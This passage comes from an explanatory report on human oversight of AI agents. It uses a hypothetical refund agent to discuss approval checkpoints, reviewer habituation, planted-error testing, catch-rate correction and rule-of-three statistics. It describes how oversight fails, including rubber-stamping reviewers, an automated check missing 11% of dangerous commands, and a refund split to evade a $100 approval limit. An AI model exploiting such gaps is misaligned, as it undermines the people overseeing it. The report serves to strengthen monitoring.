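Some actions should wait for a person even after the agent has answered thousands of requests correctly. A good record tells the retailer little about mistakes that happen once in ten thousand answers, and some of those are too serious to discover afterwards. Version 1.5 of IMDA's framework suggests four kinds of checkpoint:

- **High-stakes actions**, such as editing sensitive data, making final decisions in healthcare or law, or doing anything that could create legal liability. At the retailer, this would include replying to a customer who got an electric shock from a lamp.
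- **Irreversible actions**, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages and making payments.
- **Unusual behaviour**, such as opening a database outside the agent's job or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. A sixth refund to the same customer in a month would qualify.
- **Limits that users choose**, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount.

IMDA offers these items as examples, so the retailer doesn't have to apply the second one literally. Doing so would mean approving every refund forever, because every answer sends a message. Elsewhere, IMDA describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount. Barratt might decide that the retailer can afford to lose up to $100 on a refund to the customer's original card, and let those refunds go through without approval. If 60 refunds a week exceed $100, approving them takes three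 hours a week.

The technology company Tencent has a more detailed scheme for CodeBuddy, an agent that writes and runs software for its engineers. The defaults depend on what the agent wants to do:

| Action | Default rule |
|---|---|
| Read files | No approval |
| Edit files | Approval, which lasts for one session |
| Run a command on the computer | Approval, which can last permanently for a project or command |
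| Fetch something from the internet | Approval |
| Use an outside tool | Allow, ask or deny, depending on the organisation's rules, with an extra check when someone first connects the tool's server |

Users and organisations can change the default level for each project. Looser rules may be reasonable for routine edits to an internal documentation site, but a project with access to passwords or live systems needs stricter ones.

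Permanent approval is the weak point because an engineer may look at a command once and never see it again. CodeBuddy therefore checks for commands that resemble an approved one but do something riskier. In one of Tencent's examples, an engineer approves a command that downloads documentation. If a later version downloads the same page but also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again. A refund agent with a $100 limit needs similar protection against splitting a $300 refund into three payments.

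IMDA recommends building important limits into the software instead of relying on the agent's instructions. The retailer's payment system should reject a $150 refund that has no approval, whatever the agent concludes. IMDA also recommends refusing an action by default when nobody is available to approve it.

A person can sometimes approve limits in advance instead of each action. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director authorises the agent to use certain employee records and sets a maximum for the total transfer. The system blocks anything outside those limits, which caps the damage without anyone approving each salary. The limits don't catch underpayments, so an underpaid employee would still have to complain.

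### What a reviewer needs to see

For the cracked lamp, the clerk reviewing the refund needs the customer's message and any photograph, the order and delivery dates, the price paid, earlier refunds on the order, and the part of the returns policy that the agent applied. These should appear beside the draft reply and the refund amount. The clerk should see the delivery date in the order record itself, because an agent that misread the date will repeat the mistake in its explanation. IMDA also cautions that a model's written reasoning may not accurately explain what it did.

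IMDA advises keeping approval requests short and stating the risk clearly, without long logs or raw data. For example, when CodeBuddy proposes a complicated command to back up a database, it explains in plain language where the copy will go and that the original will stay unchanged. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests that reviewers write down their reasons before approving or rejecting them.

The reviewer also needs a written standard for a correct output. Without one, two clerks may disagree about the same refund, and the error rate will depend on who was working that day. The refund agent's standard could be as short as this:

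1. The request is for a refund on an order of up to $200. The agent has passed exchanges, warranty claims and reports of injury to a clerk.
2. The agent applied the right rule: 30 days from delivery for a change of mind, or 90 days for damage.
3. The amount is the price paid minus any earlier refund, and it goes to the original payment method.
4. Everything in the reply is true, and the reply promises nothing beyond the policy.
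5. The reply contains no other customer's personal details.

An answer that fails any of these is an error. The clerk then grades how serious it is:

| Grade | Meaning | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | No effect on the decision or the money | The reply gives the wrong colour for the lamp | Correct and record it |
| Moderate | A wrong decision, rule or amount, costing up to $50 | The agent refuses a refund for damage after 33 days | Correct it and include it in Barratt's weekly summary |
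| Serious | A loss of more than $50, or the same moderate error in several answers | The agent refunds $400 for a $40 lamp | Tell Barratt the same day |
| Critical | Possible injury, a privacy breach or a payment to the wrong account | The agent sends one customer's address to another | Suspend the agent |

Grades are useful because an error rate counts all mistakes equally. In 1,000 cases, forty wrong colours and forty overpayments both give a rate of 4%. The clerks should grade an error by the harm it could do if the agent repeated it, since the agent may have been lucky this time. If the agent pays the correct $40 under the wrong rule, that counts as a moderate error.

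Clerks should also be able to mark an answer as unclear and send it to whoever settles disputes. Before the agent starts, both clerks could grade the same 30 answers separately, and any disagreements would show which parts of the standard need rewriting. The retailer should date any later changes to the standard, because errors may fall only because the definition of an error has changed.

### What the EU AI Act requires

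The European Union's AI Act will make some of this a legal duty for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the providers that develop these systems to design each one so that the people overseeing it can understand what it can and cannot do, monitor it, and notice when something goes wrong. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

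Organisations that use these systems, which the Act calls deployers, must assign competent and trained people to oversee them, according to a SAIG guide to the Act. Article 26 also requires those people to have the necessary authority and support. For most systems, the Act doesn't specify how many people must check an output or what share of outputs they must read. But for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exemptions for policing and border control.

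Skitka's results with reminders suggest that being aware of automation bias may not do much to reduce it. A deployer could therefore meet this part of the Act with a training slide and still have reviewers who miss errors.

These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them from their original start date of 2 August 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law. An agent that shortlists job applicants would be covered from the earlier date. An agent that handles ordinary refunds probably falls outside the high-risk categories, so the retailer would have to decide for itself whether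 to adopt these safeguards.

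## Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

A clerk who has the order record, the returns policy and three minutes for each answer can still miss a wrong refund. The examples so far have assumed that clerks catch 80% of errors, but a retailer that has just started using an agent doesn't know whether its clerks catch 80% or 20%. Most of the recent evidence comes from people who supervise coding agents, and it suggests that the catch rate can be low and can fall as they review more.

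### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines how people review code that AI agents write for public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. An agent proposes a change, and a reviewer can approve it, ask for changes or just comment. The study followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such proposals and who together submitted 11,429 reviews over about seven months.

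Reviewers approved 27.9% of proposals in the first tenth of their experience and 42.4% in the last tenth. Requests for changes halved, from 11.2% of reviews to 5.6%. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review to 0.79. While 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so. Approval rose less between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%.

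Reviewers may have grown used to good code and stopped looking closely, or the agents may have improved, in which case reviewers were right to approve more. For comparison, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of code that people had written for the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of the agents' proposals and 37.8% of the human ones. By June, approval of human proposals had fallen to 29.1%, and reviewers approved agents' proposals about ten percentage points more often. Reviewers had therefore not become more lenient in general.

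This comparison doesn't rule out the possibility that the agents improved, which would also raise approval of their code without affecting approval of human code. Developers updated all four main agents during 2025, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. Approval did follow the number of reviews a person had done more closely than it followed the date. This suggests that the reviewers changed, because an update reaches everyone at about the same time. However, each reviewer's experience also grows over time, so the effects of experience and agent updates are hard to separate.

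Yu and colleagues rely most on the number of comments. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points also wrote about half a comment less per review, which they take as a sign of declining effort. This is suggestive, but reviewers also have less to comment on when the code is better.

### Tests with known errors

Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by planting known errors in the work people review. Anthropic published the largest such test in August 2026. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

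The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so this compares different people rather than the same person over time.

The automated check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked 6 that the check allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone.

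Anthropic sells the coding agent and published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Testers worked in a special environment with none of their own projects at risk, and someone protecting a real customer database might read more carefully. Anthropic doesn't report what share of safe commands auto mode blocked in the experiment, which matters because a check that blocked everything would score 100%. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that constant requests for approval don't produce safe behaviour. But he notes that the check still missed 11% of the commands it should have blocked, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's related claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

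In ordinary use, Anthropic's users reject 39% of plans and 3% of permission prompts. This gap fits the idea that people think more about one substantial decision than about dozens of small ones, but doesn't prove it, because most prompts are for safe commands and 3% may be roughly the right share to reject. A refund answer, like a plan, contains enough information for a reviewer to judge it, but a clerk who reads 500 a week may start treating them like permission prompts.

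A smaller experiment tested how well people check finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the on-screen checks did not reveal. In one of them, code for calculating a customer's balance ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases (39%).

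In 65 of the 71 failures, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test. But in 23 cases they checked only in a general way, for instance by rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own code. In five others they produced evidence of the fault but didn't recognise it. After missing a fault, participants usually rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

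The retailer can't adopt either 13.6% or 39% as its own figure. The catch rate in the second experiment ranged from 8% for one fault to 75% for another, so a different choice of faults would have changed the average. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) observe in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that most work on overseeing AI either uses artificial checking tasks or is conceptual. Still, both experiments show that approval, activity and confidence are poor evidence that a reviewer has found the errors.

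### Whether people can supervise without approving every step

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced users of the company's coding agent approve less but interrupt more. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. Experienced users interrupt about 9% of the agent's turns, compared with 5% for new users.

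Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. It also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input, and that new users may approve each action only because the product asks them to by default. An interruption doesn't always mean the user caught an error. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, but 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data also leave out times when a user should have interrupted but didn't.

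Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, are more pessimistic. They argue that supervising an agent takes subject knowledge, sustained attention and a habit of questioning, which people maintain by doing the work themselves. Once an agent does the work, people get less practice, and a long run of correct outputs gives them little reason to look closely. They then become worse at handling rare and unfamiliar failures, when the organisation needs them most. At the retailer, a clerk who no longer decides refunds by hand might forget which time limit applies to a damaged lamp.

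The argument extends one that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made in 1983 about the "ironies of automation". Mitchell and colleagues add that poor review could make the agents worse. If developers train agents on what people approve, and tired reviewers approve whatever reads well, the training will reward fluent answers over correct ones.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise in the middle of a long plan. Their evidence on lost skills comes from research on other automation, people's own accounts of struggling to stay engaged, and early work on AI-assisted writing. It doesn't establish how quickly someone who reviews an agent every day loses skill. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners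 in the programming language fixed 17% of hidden faults and advanced participants fixed 57%. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. These results support the claim that reviewers need skill in the underlying work, but they don't show that agents erode that skill.

Anthropic argues that people can supervise an agent well without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters. It warns that rules requiring approval of every step would add friction without necessarily improving safety. When its own staff used the agent, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

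The two sides partly agree. Mitchell and colleagues also want to save people's attention for decisions that need judgement, and to let them review related actions together. They disagree mainly about whether someone who has stepped back will still notice when to step in. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release. A clerk checking a refund can't test it first and has to compare it with the order and the policy.

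### Planting known errors

The retailer can measure its own clerks' catch rate in several ways, which differ in cost and in what they reveal.

| Method | Weekly cost at the retailer | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant 20 wrong answers | 1 hour of reading, plus time to write them | The share of known errors that clerks catch | How well clerks catch kinds of error that nobody planted |
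| Have a second person read 250 answers | 12.5 hours | Real errors that the first reader missed | Errors that both readers miss |
| Track the override rate | Almost nothing | That the agent, the work or the reviewing may have changed | Which of them changed |
| Track response times | Almost nothing | Reviews too short for proper reading | Whether a longer review was careful |

Airports have long planted errors of this kind. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes how threat image projection adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test, and one whose monthly results fall below a set standard must retrain. Many countries require the system, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

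For the refund agent, the procedure could be:

1. Someone in finance takes old requests and writes wrong answers to them. Some repeat mistakes the agent has made, and others are mistakes that Barratt especially fears.
2. The software mixes about 20 of these into each week's 1,000 answers at random, with order records that look current.
3. The software blocks the payment and the message for every planted answer, even if a clerk approves it.
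4. The software records whether the clerk rejected the answer, and finance checks whether the clerk named the right fault.
5. The clerk sees the result soon afterwards.
6. The retailer leaves planted answers out of the agent's track record.

The clerks should know that the retailer plants errors, but not which answers contain them. Showing them their results may improve their work. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 28% of hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. Practice may explain part of the gain. But the effect of a single reminder may not last long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this difference is tentative.

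Planting too many errors can make reviewers look better than they are. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* summarises research in which people found a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. At the retailer, 20 planted errors raise the share of wrong answers only modestly, from 4% to about 6%. If the agent improved until only 5 answers in 1,000 were wrong, the same 20 would make errors about five times as common. The measured catch rate would then probably be too high, and the retailer should plant fewer errors over a longer period.

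The planted errors also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that projected airport threats sometimes look unrealistic, and a clerk could learn to recognise a planted refund by its out-of-date order number. Even realistic errors measure only "detection of the seeded classes" (*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, 2026), meaning the kinds of error that were planted. Omissions are easy to forget when writing planted errors, and they may be hard to catch. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI systems on 100 errors planted in research papers, and all the systems struggled with omissions. The retailer's set should therefore include replies that leave something out, such as the instruction to send the lamp back.

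### Correcting the error rate

The share of planted errors that clerks catch gives only a rough estimate of their catch rate when the set is small. The table shows a hypothetical case in which clerks catch 60% of planted errors and find errors in 1% of the agent's genuine answers. The ranges are 95% Wilson confidence intervals, which work reasonably well for small samples.

| Errors planted | Errors caught | Range for the catch rate | Range for the agent's error rate |
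|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 39% to 78% | 1.3% to 2.6% |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% | 1.4% to 2.0% |
| 400 | 240 | 55% to 65% | 1.5% to 1.8% |

At 20 a week, the retailer would have 100 results after five weeks. The last column comes from a simple correction:

estimated error rate = share of answers in which reviewers found an error ÷ catch rate

If clerks find errors in 1% of answers and catch 60% of errors, the estimated error rate is 0.01 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7%. In 1,000 answers, they would have found 10 errors and missed about 7. The ranges in the table cover only the uncertainty in the catch rate. Chance also affects how many genuine errors turn up in a given week, so the full ranges are wider.

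The correction assumes that everything the clerks mark as wrong really is wrong. If they also reject a share *a* of correct answers, the share they mark as wrong, *f*, depends on the error rate *e* and the catch rate *c*:

*f* = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *a*

and therefore

*e* = (*f* − *a*) ÷ (*c* − *a*)

If *f* is 1% and *c* is 60%, raising *a* from 0 to 0.2% lowers the estimated error rate from 1.7% to 1.3%. False alarms matter this much because correct answers vastly outnumber wrong ones. The retailer can avoid the longer formula by having finance confirm each error before anyone counts it.

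A single average catch rate can also be misleading when some errors are much easier to catch than others. Suppose the retailer plants 100 errors, and clerks catch 45 of the 50 wrong amounts but only 15 of the 50 answers that apply the wrong rule. The overall catch rate is 60%. The clerks then find 10 genuine errors in 1,000 answers, 2 of them wrong amounts and 8 wrong rules. Dividing by the overall catch rate gives 10 ÷ 0.6, or about 17 errors. Correcting each kind separately gives 2 ÷ 0.9 plus 8 ÷ 0.3, or about 29. The true error rate is therefore nearer 2.9% than 1.7%, and most of the missed errors are wrong rules.

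### Second readers and rotation

A second reader can find real errors of kinds that nobody thought to plant. The two people should read the same answers separately, without the second seeing the first one's decisions. Suppose two clerks read the same 250 answers and each finds 8 errors, 6 of which both found. The first clerk caught 6 of the second clerk's 8, which suggests a catch rate of 75%. The estimated total is 8 × 8 ÷ 6, or about 11 errors. Together the clerks found 10, so they probably both missed about one.

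This estimate assumes that the two clerks' mistakes are unrelated. But both are likely to catch the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones, so the true total may be higher. Someone from finance might make a better second reader than another returns clerk, because they are less likely to miss the same errors.

Rereading only the answers that the first clerk approved takes less work but finds few errors. If the first clerk reviews every answer and catches 80% of the errors, the 968 approved answers contain about 8 errors, so a random 100 would contain fewer than one on average. The retailer could use planted errors for regular measurement and second readings mainly to discover new kinds of mistakes to plant.

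Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too large a share of an agent's work. They also suggest a second look at long runs of approvals. How long a run should be before it causes concern depends on how often the reviewer normally rejects answers. A clerk who rejects 3.2% of answers has about a 4% chance of approving any given 100 in a row, so that run is unremarkable. The chance of approving any given 300 in a row is about one in 17,000.

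Mitchell and colleagues suggest another kind of rotation, in which people alternate between doing a task with AI and doing it without. If each clerk answered requests by hand for half a day a week, both clerks would keep practising the returns policy and could take over if Barratt suspended the agent. The retailer would have to find someone else to cover about eight hours of reviewing a week. Neither paper tests how much rotation improves the catch rate, so the retailer would have to compare its own catch rate before and after.

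### Override rates and response times

IMDA recommends that organisations regularly audit their human reviewers, partly by tracking how often the reviewers reject or change what an agent does. This override rate takes almost no effort to collect. IMDA says a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, but it can equally be a sign of a good agent.

Suppose the retailer's override rate falls from 3.2% to 1.6%. If the clerks still catch 80% of errors, the agent's error rate has halved from 4% to 2%, and 4 wrong answers per 1,000 get through. But if the agent's error rate is still 4% and the clerks now catch only 40% of errors, 24 per 1,000 get through. The override rate is the same in both cases, so Barratt needs the results from the planted errors to tell them apart.

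IMDA also suggests tracking response times, since unusually short ones may indicate fatigue or automation bias. A clerk who approves a disputed refund in ten seconds has almost certainly not read the complaint, the order and the policy. Longer times are harder to interpret. Among the GitHub reviewers, the median time between an agent's proposal and the review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because proposals waited longer in a queue, while comments declined. The retailer should therefore measure response time from when a clerk opens an answer, not from when the agent finishes it.

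Even time spent on the work is an imperfect measure of whether reviewers catch errors. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the fault, so making reviewers take longer wouldn't necessarily help them catch more faults. Participants who fixed a fault also spent a larger share of their time without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that treats pauses in typing as inattention could penalise the more careful reviewers.

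Redesigning the reviewer's screen can also make review faster. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed an interface that showed a task's requirements and the assumptions an agent had made. In a test, 12 people found errors faster, but their overall accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. If the retailer redesigns the clerks' screen and review times fall, it should check the catch rate before counting the saved time as a gain.

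IMDA also advises looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. At the retailer, this works only if the software assigns answers to the two clerks at random. A clerk who receives all the damage claims will probably reject more answers than one who handles simple changes of mind, even if both are equally careful.

These measurements are also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and managers may be tempted to use them in performance reviews. People can change a number without improving their work. A clerk whose manager wants a higher override rate can reject more borderline refunds, and one whose manager wants longer reviews can leave answers open on the screen. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining. If the clerks catch 80% of planted errors in the morning but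 only 50% late in the afternoon, shorter reviewing shifts will probably help more than a warning.

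## Reviewing a new agent: what a clean record shows

Once the retailer has a rough idea of how many errors its clerks catch, it can start to interpret the agent's record. Suppose the clerks review 100 refund answers and find no errors. The observed error rate is zero, but that doesn't show that the agent never makes mistakes. The usual margin-of-error formula doesn't help, because it gives a margin of zero when no errors are found. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against relying on such formulas with fewer than a few hundred results.

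### The rule of three

The retailer can instead ask how high the error rate could be before 100 clean answers became surprising. If a share *e* of answers is wrong, and each answer is right or wrong independently of the others, the chance that *n* answers in a row are right is (1 − *e*)^*n*. Statisticians conventionally treat a result as surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening, so the borderline error rate satisfies

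(1 − *e*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *e*) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When *e* is small, ln(1 − *e*) is close to −*e*, and therefore

*e* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If people check n of an agent's answers and find no errors, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. After 100 clean answers, the bound is 3%. An agent with a higher error rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing that record.

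Doctors have used the rule since the 1980s. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch and colleagues, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations, none of which reported a major blood vessel injury that caused death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds on the risk still ranged from 0.4% to 12% per operation, because some of the series were small.

A similar calculation works when reviewers do find errors. The 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 after one error and 6.3 after two.

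| Answers reviewed | Upper bound, no errors | Upper bound, one error | Upper bound, two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| 500 | 0.60% | 0.95% | 1.25% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.21% |

Two errors in 3,000 answers are much better evidence of a low error rate than none in 100. A rule that allows no errors makes little sense, because the retailer would be more likely to break it by reviewing more answers. But each error does mean the retailer has to review more answers to reach the same confidence. In *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on software trained by trial and error, showing with 90% confidence that a failure rate is below 5% takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one or 105 with two.

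### The Bayesian version

The 95% bound doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the agent's error rate is below 3%. To calculate that chance, the retailer has to use Bayesian statistics, which starts from a "prior", a description of what someone believed before seeing the evidence.

The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After *n* clean answers, the probability that the true rate is above *e* is then (1 − *e*)^(*n* + 1). Setting this probability to 5% gives an upper bound on the error rate of about 3 ÷ (*n* + 1). For 100 clean answers, the exact bound is 2.92%, close to the 2.95% from the exact version of the earlier formula. With a uniform prior, the retailer can say there is a 95% chance that the rate is below about 3%.

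Other priors can give very different results. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) describe a new dye for medical scans that caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. But the old dye caused reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and a prior based on that figure lowers the bound to 0.11%. Winkler et al. prefer a prior based on the old dye because a uniform prior implies that the new dye had an even chance of harming more than half of all patients.

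They have a point, but whoever chooses the prior can use it to get the conclusion they want. Barratt could base the prior on the supplier's own test results and find that the agent needs hardly any review. A uniform prior is safer for this decision, unless someone with nothing to gain from less review picks a better one.

However, an upper bound is cautious only for some purposes. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. When Winkler and colleagues used the upper bound from the rule of three as the test's false-positive rate, the chance that she had the disorder was about 2%. Using their best estimate of the rate, it was about 5%. So Barratt should use the bound to decide whether to reduce review, but the best estimate to budget for refund losses.

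### How often a flawed agent looks perfect

It may be more intuitive to start from an agent with a known fault rate. An agent that is wrong 1% of the time still has a 37% chance of getting 100 answers in a row right, since 0.99^100 is about 0.37. It has an 8% chance of getting 250 right. In general,

chance of at least one error in *n* answers = 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

The next table gives the chance of a completely clean record.

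| True error rate | 100 answers | 250 answers | 500 answers | 3,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.7% | Under 0.01% | Almost none | Almost none |
| 1% | 37% | 8% | 0.7% | Almost none |
| 0.1% | 90% | 78% | 61% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 74% |

Reviewing a hundred answers is enough to expose the refund agent's 4% error rate, but it will probably miss a fault that occurs once in a thousand answers. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that a system with a 1% fault rate has less than a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without a fault. Reaching the same threshold takes 2,995 trials for a fault rate of 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%.

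### What the formulas assume

All these figures assume that errors are independent, and an agent's errors often aren't. Suppose the order database fails on one working day in a hundred, and the agent gets every answer wrong that day. Its long-run error rate is 1%. If errors were independent, 1,000 clean answers would be almost impossible. But the retailer handles 1,000 requests in five working days, so for this fault the answers amount to only five observations, and the chance that all five days are good is 0.99^5, or 95%.

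Milder clustering matters too. If answers come in groups of similar requests, such as several complaints about the same faulty lamp, statisticians divide the number of answers by a "design effect":

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the average group size and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). In Kaur's example, groups of 25 with a *ρ* of 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4. Five hundred clean answers would then give about as much information as 147 independent ones, and the upper bound would rise from 0.6% to about 2%. Kaur cautions that this is only an approximation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that when results within a group are identical, each group counts as one observation. Among the methods that *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* compared, only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave reliable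 ranges at every sample size. A retailer without a statistician can at least check whether its errors share a cause and run the review over more days.

The formulas also assume that the agent stays the same, so a new model or new instructions start a new record. Even an unchanged agent may handle a request about a cracked lamp correctly and get an identical request wrong the next day. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats consistency across repeated attempts at the same task as a basic measure of reliability. Seeing the agent get a type of request right once is therefore not enough reason for clerks to stop checking it.

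The mix of easy and hard requests also has to stay the same for the record to apply. Suppose the agent is wrong on 0.25% of change-of-mind requests and 4% of damage claims. If damage claims are a fifth of the total, the overall error rate is 1%. If a careless delivery company raises that share to half, the overall rate more than doubles to 2.1%, although the agent is no worse at either task. A gradual rollout can cause the same problem, because an agent that starts with the easiest requests builds up a record that doesn't apply to harder ones.

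Finally, the formulas assume that reviewers catch every error. If the clerks catch only 80% of errors, the bound after 250 clean answers rises from 1.2% to about 1.5%. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes a system in which agents earn autonomy through low correction rates, and recommends occasionally planting errors to check that reviewers are still paying attention.

### Separate records for each task and severity

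Because the mix of requests changes, the retailer should keep a separate record for each type. If the agent gives 250 clean answers and only 50 concern damage, the upper bound is 1.2% overall but about 6% for damage claims. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a similar practice among drug-safety specialists, who apply the rule of three separately to patients of different ages and sexes.

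Separate records also help because full review can end for some answers and continue for others. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 agent systems on 750 questions about patient records. Two were right almost equally often, 72.8% and 72.5% of the time. But to reach 76% with human help, people had to review 39.2% of one system's answers and only 29.6% of the other's. People reviewed the answers in which the agent had stated low confidence, so an agent whose confidence better predicted its mistakes needed less review.

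The most serious errors need a separate record because they are usually the rarest. Suppose the retailer wants evidence that the agent sends personal details to the wrong customer less than once in 10,000 answers. By the rule of three, it needs about 30,000 answers without a single case. That is 30 weeks of full review, which takes 1,500 hours and costs $37,500 at $25 an hour. If the clerks find one case along the way, they need to review about 47,000 answers in total.

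*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about the companies that build AI models. A model may behave safely in a small trial and still do something dangerous once it handles billions of requests. Few retailers will review 30,000 answers to rule out one kind of mistake. Retailers are better off blocking the mistake in software or requiring approval for the actions that could cause it.

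### Fixing the threshold in advance

Even a sensible threshold can mislead if Barratt checks the tally every day and ends full review at the first good moment. Suppose Barratt is waiting for 100 clean answers in a row. An agent that is wrong 4% of the time has less than a 2% chance of getting its first 100 right. But if any run of 100 will do, the average wait is

((1 − *e*)^(−*n*) − 1) ÷ *e*

answers, which comes to about 1,460. The agent would pass in about a week and a half without improving at all. If the clerks catch only 80% of its errors, it would pass after about 780 answers on average.

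Medical researchers have the same problem when they keep checking the results of an unfinished trial. If they test once, they may have a 5% chance of finding a difference between two identical treatments. If they apply the same test five times as the data come in, the chance is 14%, according to *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*. With 20 checks, one for each working day in a month, it is 25%.

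Checking more often raises the risk of a false conclusion if the review stops at the first favourable result. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) simulated 2,000 evaluations of game-playing agents in which there was no real effect to find. Stopping at the first favourable result produced a false claim in 61% of them, typically after only 59 hands. Some statistical methods, including those in *Always Valid Inference* (2015), allow continuous checking, but a small organisation will probably find it easier to set an end date and stick to it.

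Before the test begins, the retailer should write down how many answers it will review, how many errors it will allow, and what counts as an error. It also has to choose two percentages that are easy to confuse. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) distinguishes the highest acceptable error rate among answers sent without review from the acceptable risk of choosing a rule that exceeds that rate. The retailer might choose 1.25% for the error rate and 5% for the risk.

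Chatrath and colleagues add that an organisation should choose its review rule using one set of cases and test it on another. The agent passes only if the cautious end of the range around its observed rate meets the target, not just the observed rate itself. If the agent fails, the organisation can't adjust the rule and retest it on the same cases.

Weber and Taneja's system has some of these safeguards. It assesses each of an agent's skills separately, on batches of outputs that don't overlap, and a person must authorise every promotion. But promotion also requires a lower correction rate than three batches earlier. Taken literally, this means an agent with no corrections in either batch could never be promoted. Improvement is also hard to demonstrate when errors are rare. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 outputs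 before the change and as many after it. Weber and Taneja's small pilot measured the quality of an agent's drafts and didn't test whether the promotion rule works.

Barratt can still look at the results along the way and suspend the agent on any day the errors look bad. Only the decision to review less has to wait for the end date.

### What tests before launch can add

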